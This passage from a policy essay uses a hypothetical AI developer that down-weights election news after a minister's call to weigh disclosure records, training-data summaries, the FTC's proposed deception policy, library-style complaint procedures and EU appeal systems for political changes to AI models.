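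The reason given for a change has to be specific enough to check, so the record should cite the rule the developer applied and the evidence it relied on. The developer should also report what it measured, including any harm. If it tests only whether the model repeats fewer false stories, it won't notice if the model has also lost some true ones. Anyone who wants to contest the change needs an address to write to, a deadline for the reply and the job title of the person who will decide.

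### A specimen record

Suppose the developer suspended the lower weight after the minister's call and its board then approved the specimen clause. Two reviewers read 400 election articles from each of 12 large outlets without seeing the outlets' names. They found 22 fabricated articles in the news group's sample and 28 in the sample from Outlet B, which supports the minister's party. No other outlet reached the threshold of 20. The developer could publish this record:

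| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | We removed 81 fabricated election articles: 22 from the news group, 28 from Outlet B and 31 from ten other outlets. We halved the weight of the unread election articles from the news group (5,600) and Outlet B (4,000). |
| Stage | Training text. We did not change post-training, system prompts or output filters for this purpose. |
| Date | June 8, for the training run that starts on June 15 |
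| Decision | The head of training data applied the election sources clause, which the board approved on April 14. |
| Requests | On March 2, a minister (named in full) telephoned our chief executive to complain about the news group's election articles, and mentioned a government contract. On March 9, our head of government sales proposed halving the weight of those articles. We suspended that proposal on March 11. The board knew about the call when it approved the clause. The reviewers did not. |
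| Reason | To keep invented facts out of the model's answers about elections |
| Measured effect | We trained two small models, one with the change and one without. On 300 questions about the disputed result, answers that repeated an invented figure fell from 30 to 7. On 300 questions about the losing party's case, correct answers fell from 243 to 222. |
| Correction | We will add the court filings and rulings to the training text before June 15 and repeat the test. |
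| How to contest | Write to the address below. A manager who took no part in the decision will reply within 30 days. Both outlets have the list of articles we removed. |

Parts of this record are embarrassing. The first proposal came from someone who sells to the government, a week after a minister complained, and the board wrote its rule knowing about the complaint. But readers can also see that the rule affected an outlet on the minister's own side, which the original proposal would have left alone.

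The fall of 21 correct answers about the losing party's case, or 7 percentage points, could be partly due to chance. When both models answer the same questions, the margin of error depends on how many answers got worse and how many got better:

margin = 1.96 × √[(worse + better) − (worse − better)² ÷ questions] ÷ questions

If 27 answers got worse and 6 got better, the margin of error is about 3.7 percentage points, so the true loss is probably between 3 and 11 points. The full model may also behave differently from the small ones. After testing it, the developer should record the results in a second dated entry and leave the first unchanged, so that readers can compare what the developer expected with what happened.

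### Published prompts and model documentation

No large developer publishes records this detailed for its political changes, but several existing forms of disclosure provide some of the same information. For example, Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, and after the unauthorised change of May 2025, xAI promised to publish Grok's.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, the advocacy groups that deny there is any unaltered model to return to, think a law requiring companies to disclose their system prompts might survive a constitutional challenge. The prompt already exists, so a company that publishes it doesn't have to write anything new or take a side in a debate. The groups also cite *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), a study in which 89% of participants supported some level of transparency about system prompts. That could mean anything from a one-line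 summary to the full text, and people may support disclosure without intending to read a prompt. Still, few participants seem to have thought that companies should keep their prompts entirely secret.

Publishing the prompt would not reveal the hypothetical change, because the developer made it to the training text. Readers also can't reliably predict a prompt's effect from its wording. The three groups quote a research review that found contradictory claims about what such instructions can achieve. A company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model can also add a prompt that the original developer never publishes.

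Developers also publish model cards, which give technical information about a model in a fixed format. A study of 32,000 model cards, which the three groups cite, found that most widely downloaded models have one, but that some cards are much more informative than others. A card usually describes one finished model, so if it lists a score of 90% on election questions, a reader can't tell that the previous version scored 95%.

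The three groups think it is too early for a law requiring developers to report results on standard tests, because a review of existing tests found weaknesses in nearly every paper it examined. For now, they would rather companies used test results to back up claims they already make in their advertising.

### Training-data summaries in the EU and California

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older ones have until August 2027 to comply. In the European Commission's template, developers describe their main datasets and list the websites that supplied the most text, which for a large company means the top 10% of the domains it scraped.

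The news group's website would probably appear on such a list even if the developer lowered its weight, because the ranking depends on how much text the developer collected from each site. The template also has a section on removing illegal content, but describing other kinds of filtering is optional. A reader could therefore learn from the summary that the model had access to the group's articles, but not that the developer had halved their influence.

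California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, comes closer to what a reader needs. Developers must post a high-level summary of their training datasets, stating whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data and why. However, a developer could probably comply by writing that it filtered news articles to improve quality. It is also unclear whether giving articles a lower weight counts as modifying a dataset that still contains all of them. Neither law requires the developer to report who asked for a change or how it affected the model's answers.

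### Notices inside an answer

A notice in the answer itself reaches people who would never look for a prompt or a data summary. The Oversight Board wants one whenever government pressure affects an answer. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a submission from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), proposes labels on answers that rely heavily on media controlled by adversarial governments. FDD compares this to the American rule that people who endorse a product must reveal hidden connections to the seller. The developer would only have to say where the information came from, not decide whether the source was right.

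This is practical when a chatbot searches for documents to answer a question, because the developer can see which ones it used. It is much harder for facts the model learned in training, because an ordinary sentence about an election may reflect thousands of articles and nobody can say reliably which of them mattered. FDD's proposal also fails the reversal test as it stands, because if users should know that an answer relies on a government's own media, the label should apply to friendly governments too.

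For the example change, the developer could add a line to answers about the disputed election: "We changed how our model learns from news coverage of this election. See the record." That would be accurate without implying that the change affected that particular answer.

### Confidential records and outside inspectors

Some information is too sensitive to publish, but important enough that people outside the developer should see it. The developer can put it in a confidential record and open that record to outside inspectors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had this kind of access at Anthropic in 2026.

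METR is known mainly for studying what AI systems can do and whether they could become dangerous, not for studying political balance. But full access to the hypothetical developer's internal records would give outside inspectors more evidence about motive than any other form of disclosure. They could read the developer's messages from March, compare them with the published record and ask the head of government sales why he made his proposal. They could also see the exact weight of every source and run their own questions on both small models.

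Users would have to trust the inspectors, who see material that nobody else can check. A developer might also demand the right to redact the inspectors' reports, then use it to remove the fact that matters most, such as the minister's name. The agreement should therefore bar the developer from redacting the source of a request. It should also guarantee the inspectors' access for a fixed period, so that the developer can't end it when they start asking about a contract.

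Inspectors also need to know that nobody wrote the private record months later. A developer can help by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. On March 11, the developer writes down what the minister said, adds a long random number so that outsiders can't guess the text, and publishes only the hash. When inspectors receive the file, they calculate the hash again. If the two hashes match, the file existed by March 11 and nobody has changed it since. The hash can't show that the account was honest or that the developer recorded every call.

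The table below compares what each form would normally show about the change in the specimen record.

| Form of disclosure | The change itself | Who asked for it | The reason | Its effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published system prompt | No | No | No | No |
| Model card | Perhaps in outline | No | Perhaps in outline | Only general test results |
| EU training summary | No, only the main sources | No | No | No |
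| California training summary | Perhaps that filtering took place | No | A general purpose | No |
| Notice in an answer | That a change took place | Only if the notice names the person | Only briefly | No |
| Confidential record with inspectors | Yes | Yes, if someone wrote it down | Yes, with internal messages to test it | Yes |

### The FTC's theory of deception

The EU and California require developers to publish certain facts about their training data, regardless of what they have promised users. By contrast, under a policy that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, proposed on July 1, 2026, a company that hides ideological steering may be deceiving its customers, and a prominent disclosure may prevent the deception. The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments until July 31 (FTC, 2026). At the end of August, the Federal Register, the US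 government's official journal, still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

The theory rests on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC argues that AI companies advertise their systems as tools for solving problems, and so imply that the systems are designed to produce the best output that technology and resources allow. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the FTC's conclusion that consumers reasonably expect "truthful and accurate outputs". A company that secretly steers its model towards some other objective is therefore likely to mislead them.

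A company can avoid this by telling users what its model aims to do. Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that a line in the terms of service would not be enough, and that the disclosure must be more prominent the further the steering departs from what users expect. Ordinary mistakes caused by technical limits don't count as deception, and neither does blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks.

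Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, points out that the theory applies to companies' claims about their models, not to the models' output. A company could build a left-wing chatbot as long as it did not claim or imply that the chatbot was neutral. But the FTC thinks almost every AI company implies neutrality just by selling a problem-solving tool, so few could avoid the implication by saying nothing about neutrality. Moriarty notes that in *International Harvester*, an earlier case, the FTC declined to treat pure silence as deception because there would have been almost no limit to what counted.

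According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC's examples of steering include changing outputs in response to political or public pressure. If the hypothetical developer had quietly halved the news group's weight to please the minister, the FTC's theory could apply. If its real aim was to remove invented vote counts, it was pursuing accuracy, which the FTC thinks users expect.

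### Facts and confessions

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF want the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that the disclosure it describes is "a profession of belief", because a company would have to announce that it had put an ideology ahead of accuracy. They compare this to a compulsory flag salute or loyalty oath. A developer that believes its model treats a subject fairly would have to admit to a bias it doesn't think the model has, or risk a lawsuit.

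The groups support transparency in general, but they distinguish between requiring a company to disclose facts and requiring it to characterise itself. American courts generally let the government require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. The groups think this might include what data a company trained a model on, the instructions in its existing system prompt, and how the model performed on a published test. It would not include a statement that the company's values conflict with accuracy. They quote a similar distinction from an article on training-data laws, according to which a requirement to name data sources is easier to defend than a requirement to assess possible bias.

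The American Civil Liberties Union's *AI Policy Statement; Matter No. P264200* (2026), which cites the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Moody v. NetChoice*, also objects that the standard for disclosure is too open-ended. A disclosure must be "adequate to shift consumer expectations", which would give officials wide discretion over editorial decisions. Courts have repeatedly rejected laws that made online platforms explain their policy views on divisive subjects.

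Opposition also came from the right. The Washington Legal Foundation, which promotes free enterprise, published *WLF Urges FTC to Withdraw Unconstitutional "Ideological Bias" Proposal* (2026). The libertarian Cato Institute shared the FTC's concern that state laws could distort AI outputs but questioned the agency's remedy.

The specimen record shows why the groups' line is useful. Readers learn a lot from the statement that the developer halved the weight of 5,600 articles from one outlet and 4,000 from another, and an inspector can check that claim. A statement such as "Our model favours the governing party" would be less informative and harder to check, and the developer might sincerely deny it.

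Dates, weights and test results are facts, but a developer's reason for a change is partly an account of its motives, and calling an article fabricated is a judgment that the publisher may dispute. A developer can include both voluntarily. If a law required a reason, many companies would probably publish a safe sentence written by their lawyers. It would be better to require facts that help others work out the reason, such as who proposed the change and when.

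### The strongest support for the FTC

Bilal Sayyed, a critic of the draft, offers the best-qualified support for disclosure. He is a former director of the FTC's Office of Policy Planning and now works at the think tank TechFreedom. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), he agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if a company designed it to pursue objectives materially different from those they would expect. He also considers it settled law that a company's motive, such as protecting its reputation or complying with a political demand, does not excuse misleading its customers. And he agrees with the FTC that fine print can't correct a misleading impression.

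Disclosure also has practical value because customers may never notice that an answer leaves out a court ruling, whereas they would soon discover a fault in a kettle. They won't switch to a competitor over a fault they can't see, so the company loses no business as a result.

Sayyed thinks the FTC has not shown that users have the expectations it attributes to them. The FTC relies on slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner", which he regards as vague boasting that consumers don't take literally. It also cites a figure that people accept AI answers more than 90% of the time without checking them. This shows that people rely on the answers, but not what they believe about how the company trained the model. He wants surveys or similar evidence for each company's claims.

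Sayyed also objects that the FTC applies its principle selectively. Its examples of steering concern equity and left-wing ideology, and it exempts some safety refusals without explaining why users would expect those but not other hidden objectives. The evidence that companies are secretly training models to distort facts is one news report about an employee's remarks. He recommends one rule for every undisclosed objective, whatever its politics, and a guarantee that companies can comply by making an accurate, factual disclosure.

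His most useful suggestion is to confine the theory to verifiable claims, such as that a system followed a stated constraint, consulted named sources or avoided specified data. If the hypothetical developer published its election sources clause and then secretly exempted Outlet B, it would have made a false statement about its own conduct. The FTC could prove this from internal records without deciding which party was right about the election.

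Sayyed's colleagues at TechFreedom would limit the FTC further. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, point out that the agency has never policed non-commercial speech for accuracy. In 2004, its chairman declined to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because that would have required evaluating the news itself. The *Encyclopedia Americana* of 1922 promised accuracy and fairness without political bias, a stronger promise than most AI companies make. Szóka, Jung and Boulton also dispute the claim that motive is irrelevant, since the FTC's authority covers commercial speech and an economic motive is part of what makes speech commercial.

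These precedents are a strong argument against enforcing a broad promise such as "truth-seeking". They are a much weaker argument against enforcing a specific promise about procedure, because checking whether two reviewers read 400 articles doesn't require evaluating any of the articles. Szóka and colleagues also accept that an AI system may be deceiving users if it recommends products because of a hidden financial interest. The minister's contract would give the developer such an interest in what its model says about an election, but what the model says is political speech, so it is not obvious which rule would apply.

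FDD suggests a modest use of the FTC's authority that avoids some of these difficulties. If a company advertises accuracy, the FTC could treat good records of its main data sources, and of how it decides what shapes its answers, as evidence that it has a basis for the claim. In *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026), the law firm Steptoe has already told companies to consider whether they properly document decisions about steering. One risk is that companies will respond by promising less, for example by never publishing a clause on election sources so that they can't break it.

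Even an ideal version of the FTC's policy would address only deception. A developer could announce on its front page that it had removed court rulings at a minister's request. Nobody would be misled, but the model's users would still be missing the rulings.

### What disclosure costs

Companies spend a lot of money working out how much of each source to use, and a competitor could save that money by copying the result, which is a fair reason not to publish the whole training mix. EU law already allows for this, since the training summary is supposed to be broad in scope without being technically detailed. The specimen record reveals very little, because it shows that two weights fell by half but not what they were. Trade secrecy is a poor reason to hide who asked for the change, since knowing that a minister requested it would not give a competitor any technique to copy.

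A publisher may sue a developer that names its outlet and accuses it of fabrication. The developer can reduce this risk by sending the publisher the list of articles and the evidence before publishing the record, and by describing what the reviewers found instead of calling the outlet dishonest. It could leave out the names, but then nobody outside could check whether it treated both sides alike.

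Publishing a rule also helps outlets evade it. If a filter looks for certain words, a dishonest outlet can stop using them. The specimen clause is harder to evade because people read the articles, but an outlet could dilute its fabrications with accurate articles. At its current rate of 5%, the news group has roughly an even chance of reaching the threshold. If it kept every fabrication but published another 4,000 short, accurate articles on local results, the rate would fall to 3% and the group would almost certainly stay below the threshold.

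This is a realistic concern, since FDD describes governments that already publish large amounts of free material partly to influence what AI models learn. The developer could sample articles in proportion to their length, so that hundreds of short bulletins would count for less. It could also publish the definition of fabrication and the threshold in advance but keep the sample secret until the reviewers have finished. Some filters against spam and coordinated propaganda may have to remain confidential for longer, but inspectors should be able to see them.

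People also start to ignore notices. If one political answer in 200 concerns the disputed election, a notice on every political answer would be irrelevant 199 times out of 200. The developer should therefore put its notice only on answers about that election. Even then, few people will follow its link to the record. FDD cites Pew Research Center research in which people clicked on a source in an AI search summary only 1% of the time. If a million people saw the notice and 1% opened the record, 10,000 people would read it, and some of them might work for the outlets the record names.

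## Handling requests for reconsideration

The news group reads the specimen record and believes that several of the articles the developer removed were accurate. The record includes an address for complaints, but a fair answer depends on who reads the complaint, what standard they judge it by, and what happens to the model in the meantime. Librarians have a procedure for handling complaints. Most of the complaints they receive ask for an item to be removed, but the same steps can work for the news group's request to have its articles restored.

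### The library procedure, step by step

A complaint usually starts as a conversation. The American Library Association's *How to Respond to Challenges and Concerns about Library Resources* advises staff to listen, ask whether the person has read the whole work, and find out what they want, without agreeing or promising to act. This stops an employee from taking a book off the shelf just to end an argument. Some people only want to be heard. Under a sample school procedure in the association's *Informal Complaints*, staff don't remove anything on the basis of a conversation alone, and close the matter if they don't receive a written form within two weeks.

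The association's *Sample Reconsideration or Statement of Concern Form* turns a grievance into a claim that someone can check by asking which parts of the work the person examined, what concerns them and what they want the library to do. It also asks what the work does well, which makes the complainant look for merit, as Asheim thought a selector should. Officials have to follow the same procedure as everyone else, and they can't complain in private because the completed form becomes a public record. The Island Trees board members would have had to fill in eleven forms, one for each item.

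A committee then reads the whole work, so that it doesn't judge a novel by one paragraph read aloud at a meeting. The association's *Reconsideration Committees* recommends an odd number of members to prevent ties. It also recommends publishing each member's role, such as teacher or parent, but not their name. Anonymity protects members from pressure but makes conflicts of interest harder for outsiders to notice.

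The book stays on the shelf during the review. Otherwise anyone could remove a book for a month by filing a form, and repeated requests could keep it off the shelf for good. The Massachusetts Board of Library Commissioners' *Requests for Reconsideration* suggests putting this rule on the form.

The committee compares the book with the library's selection policy and reports both majority and minority opinions, according to the association's *Guidelines for Reconsideration Committees*. The complainant gets a written answer with reasons based on the policy, so they have something specific to appeal against. The association's *Formal Reconsideration* also tells staff to prepare a file listing the criteria the book meets, its awards and its positive reviews. It doesn't mention negative reviews, so the file favours keeping the book. A developer should also include the evidence against its own decision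 in its file.

Appeals guard against a committee's mistakes. The association's *Statement of Policy* would let people appeal whether they want a work removed or kept, since otherwise only mistakes against one side would be reviewed. Arlington Public Library in Virginia gives its committee 30 days to decide and the complainant 14 days to appeal to the director.

Finally, the decision stands for a fixed period, which is three years on the sample form. Without this rule, opponents of a book could keep filing the same complaint until they got a sympathetic committee.

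### Who challenges books now

This procedure suits a parent worried about one book, but few challenges now look like that. The American Library Association's *Censorship by the Numbers* (2026) counted 4,235 different titles that people tried to remove or restrict in 2025, five fewer than the 2023 record and far above the average of 273 a year between 2001 and 2020. Libraries removed 5,668 books, or 66% of the total challenged, and restricted access to another 920. There were more removals than titles, apparently because the association counts a title again when someone challenges it elsewhere.

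Board members and administrators brought 40% of the challenges, elected officials and other parts of government 31%, and pressure groups 21%. Parents brought about 3% and individual library users about 1%. The association adds the first three groups together to get its headline figure of 92%, and says pressure groups influenced the decision-makers.

The percentages seem to be based on the number of books challenged, not the number of complainants. If 5,668 removals were 66% of the total, there were about 8,590 challenges to individual books, and the 7,884 that the association attributes to organised campaigns are 92% of that. One official who challenged 500 books would therefore count for more than 100 parents who challenged one each. The association also campaigns against book bans, and its figures are incomplete because they rely on press coverage and librarians' voluntary reports. Even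 so, people with official or administrative authority brought 71% of the challenges it recorded, so a procedure designed to protect librarians from angry visitors now has to protect them from their superiors.

Lists of books also take a long time to review. The association recorded 487 attempts against books, averaging nearly 18 books each. If five committee members each spend six hours on a book, one book takes 30 hours and 18 take 540. A list of 100 would take 3,000 hours, well over a year of full-time work for one person. A committee facing that much work may skim the books or simply accept the list.

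The American Library Association suggests accepting one item per form and limiting each person to, for example, one challenge a month or three a year. At three a year, one person would need more than 33 years to challenge 100 books, but 34 people could do it in a year. Arlington lets its committee take up to 180 days when it receives many requests.

None of this stops a board member from ordering a removal without filling in a form. The *Statement of Policy* therefore also says that no single administrator should be able to remove an item, but that rule works only if someone is willing to enforce it against their employer.

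### State laws that help or weaken the procedure

Some American states have turned parts of this procedure into law. New Jersey's Freedom to Read Act, signed in December 2024, requires school boards and public libraries to adopt written policies on selecting and removing material. Only people with a defined interest, such as residents or pupils' parents, can make a formal request. The item stays available during the review, and the act protects staff from legal liability if they follow it in good faith.

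Florida's 2023 school law, by contrast, required schools to withdraw a book within five school days if someone objected that it was pornographic or described sexual conduct, and to keep it from pupils until the objection was resolved. An objector could therefore get a book removed, at least temporarily, before anyone had judged it. In 2024, the state limited residents without children in the schools to one objection a month. This reduced the strain on schools, but they still had to withhold challenged books during a review.

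Under Utah's 2024 law, if three school districts remove a book because it meets the state's strictest definition of sexual material, every other district generally has to remove it too, even if no committee there has read the book.

Other proposals would penalise libraries or their staff with lawsuits, fines or jail. In 2026, the American Library Association's *It's Right to Read Day* counted at least 40 such bills. A librarian who might be prosecuted over a book has a strong reason to remove it before a committee reviews it.

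The association advises libraries to obey such laws while they are in force, record what they remove, and store it so that they can put it back if a court overturns the law. A developer should likewise record and store the text it filters out and the model it had before the change.

### Adapting the procedure to a model

A developer should first decide who may complain. The *Statement of Policy* warns that a narrow rule leads people to bring challenges outside the procedure, while a broad one invites pressure groups to flood it with complaints. A library can limit complaints to local residents, but a model's users may live anywhere. A developer could accept complaints from anyone who has used the model and from any publisher whose material a recorded change affects. A minister could complain on the same form, and the developer would publish the request.

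The item under review is harder to define. "The model is biased" is too broad for a panel to decide, and a single answer is too narrow because answers vary by chance. If a model leaves a court ruling out of 10% of its answers, a reviewer who asks once will usually miss the omission, but one who asks 20 times has about an 88% chance of seeing it. The item should be one entry in the change record for a publisher and one fact or claim for a user, with staff testing the user's item through several wordings of the question. Just as a panel would read a whole book, it should read all the answers and the affected documents rather than one screenshot.

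This definition also helps with organised campaigns, which can use AI to write thousands of complaints. If 10,000 people object to the same entry, the panel can review it once. The number of complaints may show that people care about the change, but not whether the developer followed its policy. The panel should not limit the number of articles per complaint, because one change can affect thousands of a publisher's articles. A decision should stand until the developer trains a new model or someone brings new evidence, rather than for three years, which is longer than most models last.

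The library rule about access suggests keeping the version from before the disputed change in use. If the developer has not yet trained the new weights, it can wait. If it has already released the changed model, going back may undo unrelated improvements, such as security fixes, so the developer could offer the older version alongside the new one. Urgent factual errors need an exception. If a model gives the wrong polling date the day before an election, the developer should correct it first and have the correction reviewed afterwards.

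Under the specimen record, one manager who took no part in the decision would reply to the request. A panel of five would be safer, with a range of political views and at least two members from outside the company. Nobody who made the decision or sells to governments should sit on it. A non-voting engineer can explain which remedies are possible. The developer can keep members' names private, but it should publish their roles and ask an outside inspector to check for conflicts of interest.

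The right remedy depends on the stage at which the problem arose. The times below are rough estimates for a large model.

| Stage | Remedy | Likely time | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Restore the earlier wording | Minutes | Other companies may have copied the instruction into their own prompts |
| Output filter | Remove or narrow the rule | Hours or days | The rule may also block harmful answers |
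| Search sources | Readmit the outlet or add the missing document | Hours or days | This helps only when the chatbot searches |
| Post-training | Correct the raters' instructions and train again | Days or weeks | Other answers may change too |
| Training text | Restore the documents or their weight, then train further or wait for the next model | Weeks or months | Further training may not fully reproduce what the model would have learned |

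If filtering has left a model without a fact, the developer can make a document containing that fact available through search while preparing the next training run. But the developer should keep the complaint open, because the fact will still be missing whenever someone uses the model without search.

### The EU's complaint system

The closest working precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online services such as social networks. A service that hosts users' content must give them a statement of reasons when it removes or restricts that content. Under Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, users of an online platform have at least six months to complain to the platform electronically and free of charge. People can also complain if the platform rejected their report of illegal content.

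A user can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The Irish media regulator's page *How can I dispute a platform decision?* says that this costs little or nothing and that the user can still go to court. The body's decision does not bind the platform.

Pingen (2026), in *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, reports that users contested 165 million decisions at the internal stage and that platforms overturned about 30% of them. *DSA appeals*, a blog post based on the largest platforms' own reports, finds that in the second half of 2025, platforms that disclosed outcomes wholly or partly reversed 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints they decided. Google Search logged another 17.8 million complaints without disclosing outcomes, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 28% to 56%.

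These rates don't measure how often platforms make mistakes, because users mainly contest the decisions they think are wrong. Still, a second review changes millions of decisions, even when the company reviews its own decisions.

The outside bodies handle far fewer cases. Pingen puts the number at more than 1,800. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, received nearly 10,000 disputes between November 2024 and August 2025, according to The Sun (Malaysia)'s *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. About 3,300 were within its scope, and it issued roughly 1,500 decisions. The centre complained that YouTube was denying users meaningful access to the process. YouTube replied that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to receive users' data. A developer that sets up an outside panel should therefore agree in advance what evidence the panel will see and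 how the panel will protect that evidence.

### Whether the EU system reaches chatbots

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists six services that the centre covers, all social media platforms. But EU law has begun to apply to chatbots in other ways. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet additional duties, including assessing and reducing risks to elections and fundamental rights.

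This probably doesn't give ChatGPT's users a right to contest its answers. The rules on internal complaints and outside dispute bodies apply to online platforms, which the act defines separately from search engines. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is partly a platform, because users can publish customised versions of it called GPTs. But it accepts that the model's own answers are not hosted content, because the model, not the user, produces them. Google Search's figures suggest that a search engine can run a complaint system, whether or not the law requires one.

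Grok may be in a different position because it is built into X. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source said the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network. Even on a platform, though, the right to complain covers only restrictions on users' content and accounts, and rejected reports of illegal content, so it does not cover a fact missing from an answer.

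The designation could still help the news group indirectly. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI's risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility, because the act names media pluralism as a risk. Approved researchers will also be able to request data. If the hypothetical developer had the same duties, researchers might discover that its chatbot rarely cites the group, but they could not order the developer to reconsider.

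### What developers offer now

OpenAI's appeal process covers a different kind of decision. *Transparency & content moderation* (May 2026) lists penalties such as warnings, account restrictions and blocked search results. Users can appeal when OpenAI acts because of their content or activity, and by July OpenAI had added a dedicated form. A publisher whose pages were blocked from search results might try to use it. The process doesn't mention publishers whose articles are given less weight in training, or users who receive an incomplete answer.

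OpenAI also lets the creator of a customised GPT appeal if the company stops them from sharing it. According to OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing*, the creator may still be able to use the GPT privately during the review, but can't share or edit it. Under the library rule, by contrast, the disputed item stays available to everyone during a review.

Many chatbots have a button for marking an answer as bad, and vendors to the US government must give federal users a way to report problems. These routes can alert a developer to a problem, but they don't promise the user a reasoned reply, and reports sent through a form may also go unanswered. In 2025, a campaign group tested OpenAI's reporting channel and titled its findings *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Twenty reports is a small sample, and they concerned harmful content, not politics. Still, a developer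 should publish how many complaints it answers and how quickly.

### The news group complains

The news group files its complaint on June 10, two days after the developer publishes the specimen record. The group says six of its 22 removed articles were not fabricated, and attaches correction notices and source documents. It asks the developer to restore the six and return its 5,600 unread articles to full weight.

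The developer promised a reply within 30 days, but the training run starts on June 15, so the group could win its complaint after the new model has learned from the reduced text. The developer should have published the record at least a month earlier. Since it didn't, it should delay the run. If it can't because it has already booked the computers, it could keep the old model in service and promise to adjust the new model's weights if the complaint succeeds.

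The panel reads all 81 removed articles, with the outlets' names taken out, so that it applies the same standard to everyone. This takes each member 27 hours, at 20 minutes per article. On July 5, it decides that four of the group's articles should not have counted as fabricated. Three contained mistakes that the group had since corrected, and one accurately reported a candidate's false claim. The panel finds the same kinds of error in three of Outlet B's removed articles.

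The news group now has 18 fabricated articles in its sample, below the threshold of 20, so its unread articles must return to full weight. Outlet B has 25, so its unread articles stay at reduced weight. The developer restores the seven articles but not the group's other 18, two of which the group had contested. Each outlet gets an explanation for each of its articles that it contested or the panel restored, and the developer publishes the decision with any dissent. Outlet B can appeal, and so can a user who thinks the panel was too generous to the news group.

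The training run is due to last 50 days, and 20 have passed. To give the group's unread articles their full average weight, the developer has to raise them above normal for the remaining 60% of the run:

weight for the rest of the run = (1 − share completed × weight so far) ÷ (1 − share completed)

This gives (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) ÷ 0.6, or about 1.33 times the normal weight. The result may differ from training at full weight throughout, because the order of the training text can affect what a model learns. The developer should therefore test the finished model on the same election questions before closing the complaint.

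The group may also argue that the minister's telephone call was the real reason for the change. The panel can judge whether staff applied the clause correctly, but the board knew about the call when it approved that clause. An outside inspector with access to the board's records should examine this part of the complaint.

### A reader complains

In October, a woman asks the finished model about the vote in her district. The answer doesn't mention an official recount, which moved 1,900 votes without changing the winner. She has never heard of the change record and doesn't know how the developer weights news articles, so the form should ask her only for the question, the answer, the missing fact and a source for it. The developer should find the stage that caused the gap.

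Staff ask about the district's vote 20 times in different wordings, and 17 answers leave out the recount. When they paste in the election office's report, the model describes the recount correctly, which suggests that it had not learned about it. They also test the two small models from the specimen record. Neither can describe the recount, even the one trained without the change. This isn't conclusive, because small models learn fewer facts than large ones. But a search of the training text finds only four articles on the recount, so thin coverage is the most likely cause of the omission.

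The complaint is justified if the policy promises an accurate account of elections, even though nobody at the developer censored anything. Staff can resolve it without the panel by adding the report that day to the documents the chatbot searches, putting it in the training text for the next model, and writing to tell the complainant what they have done. If she had also asked for the model to say that the recount proved fraud, staff should have refused that part, sent her the report's finding of a counting error, and told her how to appeal to the panel.

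## Deciding whether a fair process is enough

By October, the hypothetical developer has a written clause, a public record and a panel that has overruled it once. Someone who distrusts the developer could still object that a careful procedure can approve a bad decision. Health policy has a well-developed debate about this, because insurers and hospitals also have to refuse people things they have good reasons to want.

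### Accountability for reasonableness

In 1997, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin asked why patients should accept an insurer's refusal to pay for a treatment. They called their answer "accountability for reasonableness" and published an update in *Accountability for reasonableness* (2008). Badano (2017), in *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism*, notes that the British health service, the Mexican government and the World Health Organization have all used their approach as a guide.

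Daniels thought principles of justice were too general to settle most rationing disputes. A hospital can't use them to work out how many small benefits would outweigh one large one, for example. The specimen record raises a similar problem. In the developer's test, the change prevented 23 answers that repeated an invented figure, but it also lost 21 correct answers about the losing party's case. No theory of accuracy determines how many correct answers are worth losing to prevent one false answer, and reasonable people could disagree about it.

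When people can't agree on the right result, they may still agree on who should decide and how. *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* (2026) describes this as the difference between justice and legitimacy. A decision is legitimate if the people who lose by it can accept the moral authority of those who made it. Daniels and Sabin set four conditions for legitimacy, and each has a counterpart in the library's procedures.

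| Condition | In health care | In a library | For the hypothetical developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity | The insurer publishes its decisions and its reasons | Selection policy and written replies | The election sources clause and the change record |
| Relevant reasons | Fair-minded people agree that the reasons bear on good care within a budget | Selection criteria | The rule against invented facts |
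| Appeal and revision | Patients can challenge a decision, and new evidence can change it | Reconsideration | The complaints panel |
| Enforcement | A regulator or the institution itself makes sure the other conditions hold | The governing board | The company's board and outside inspectors |

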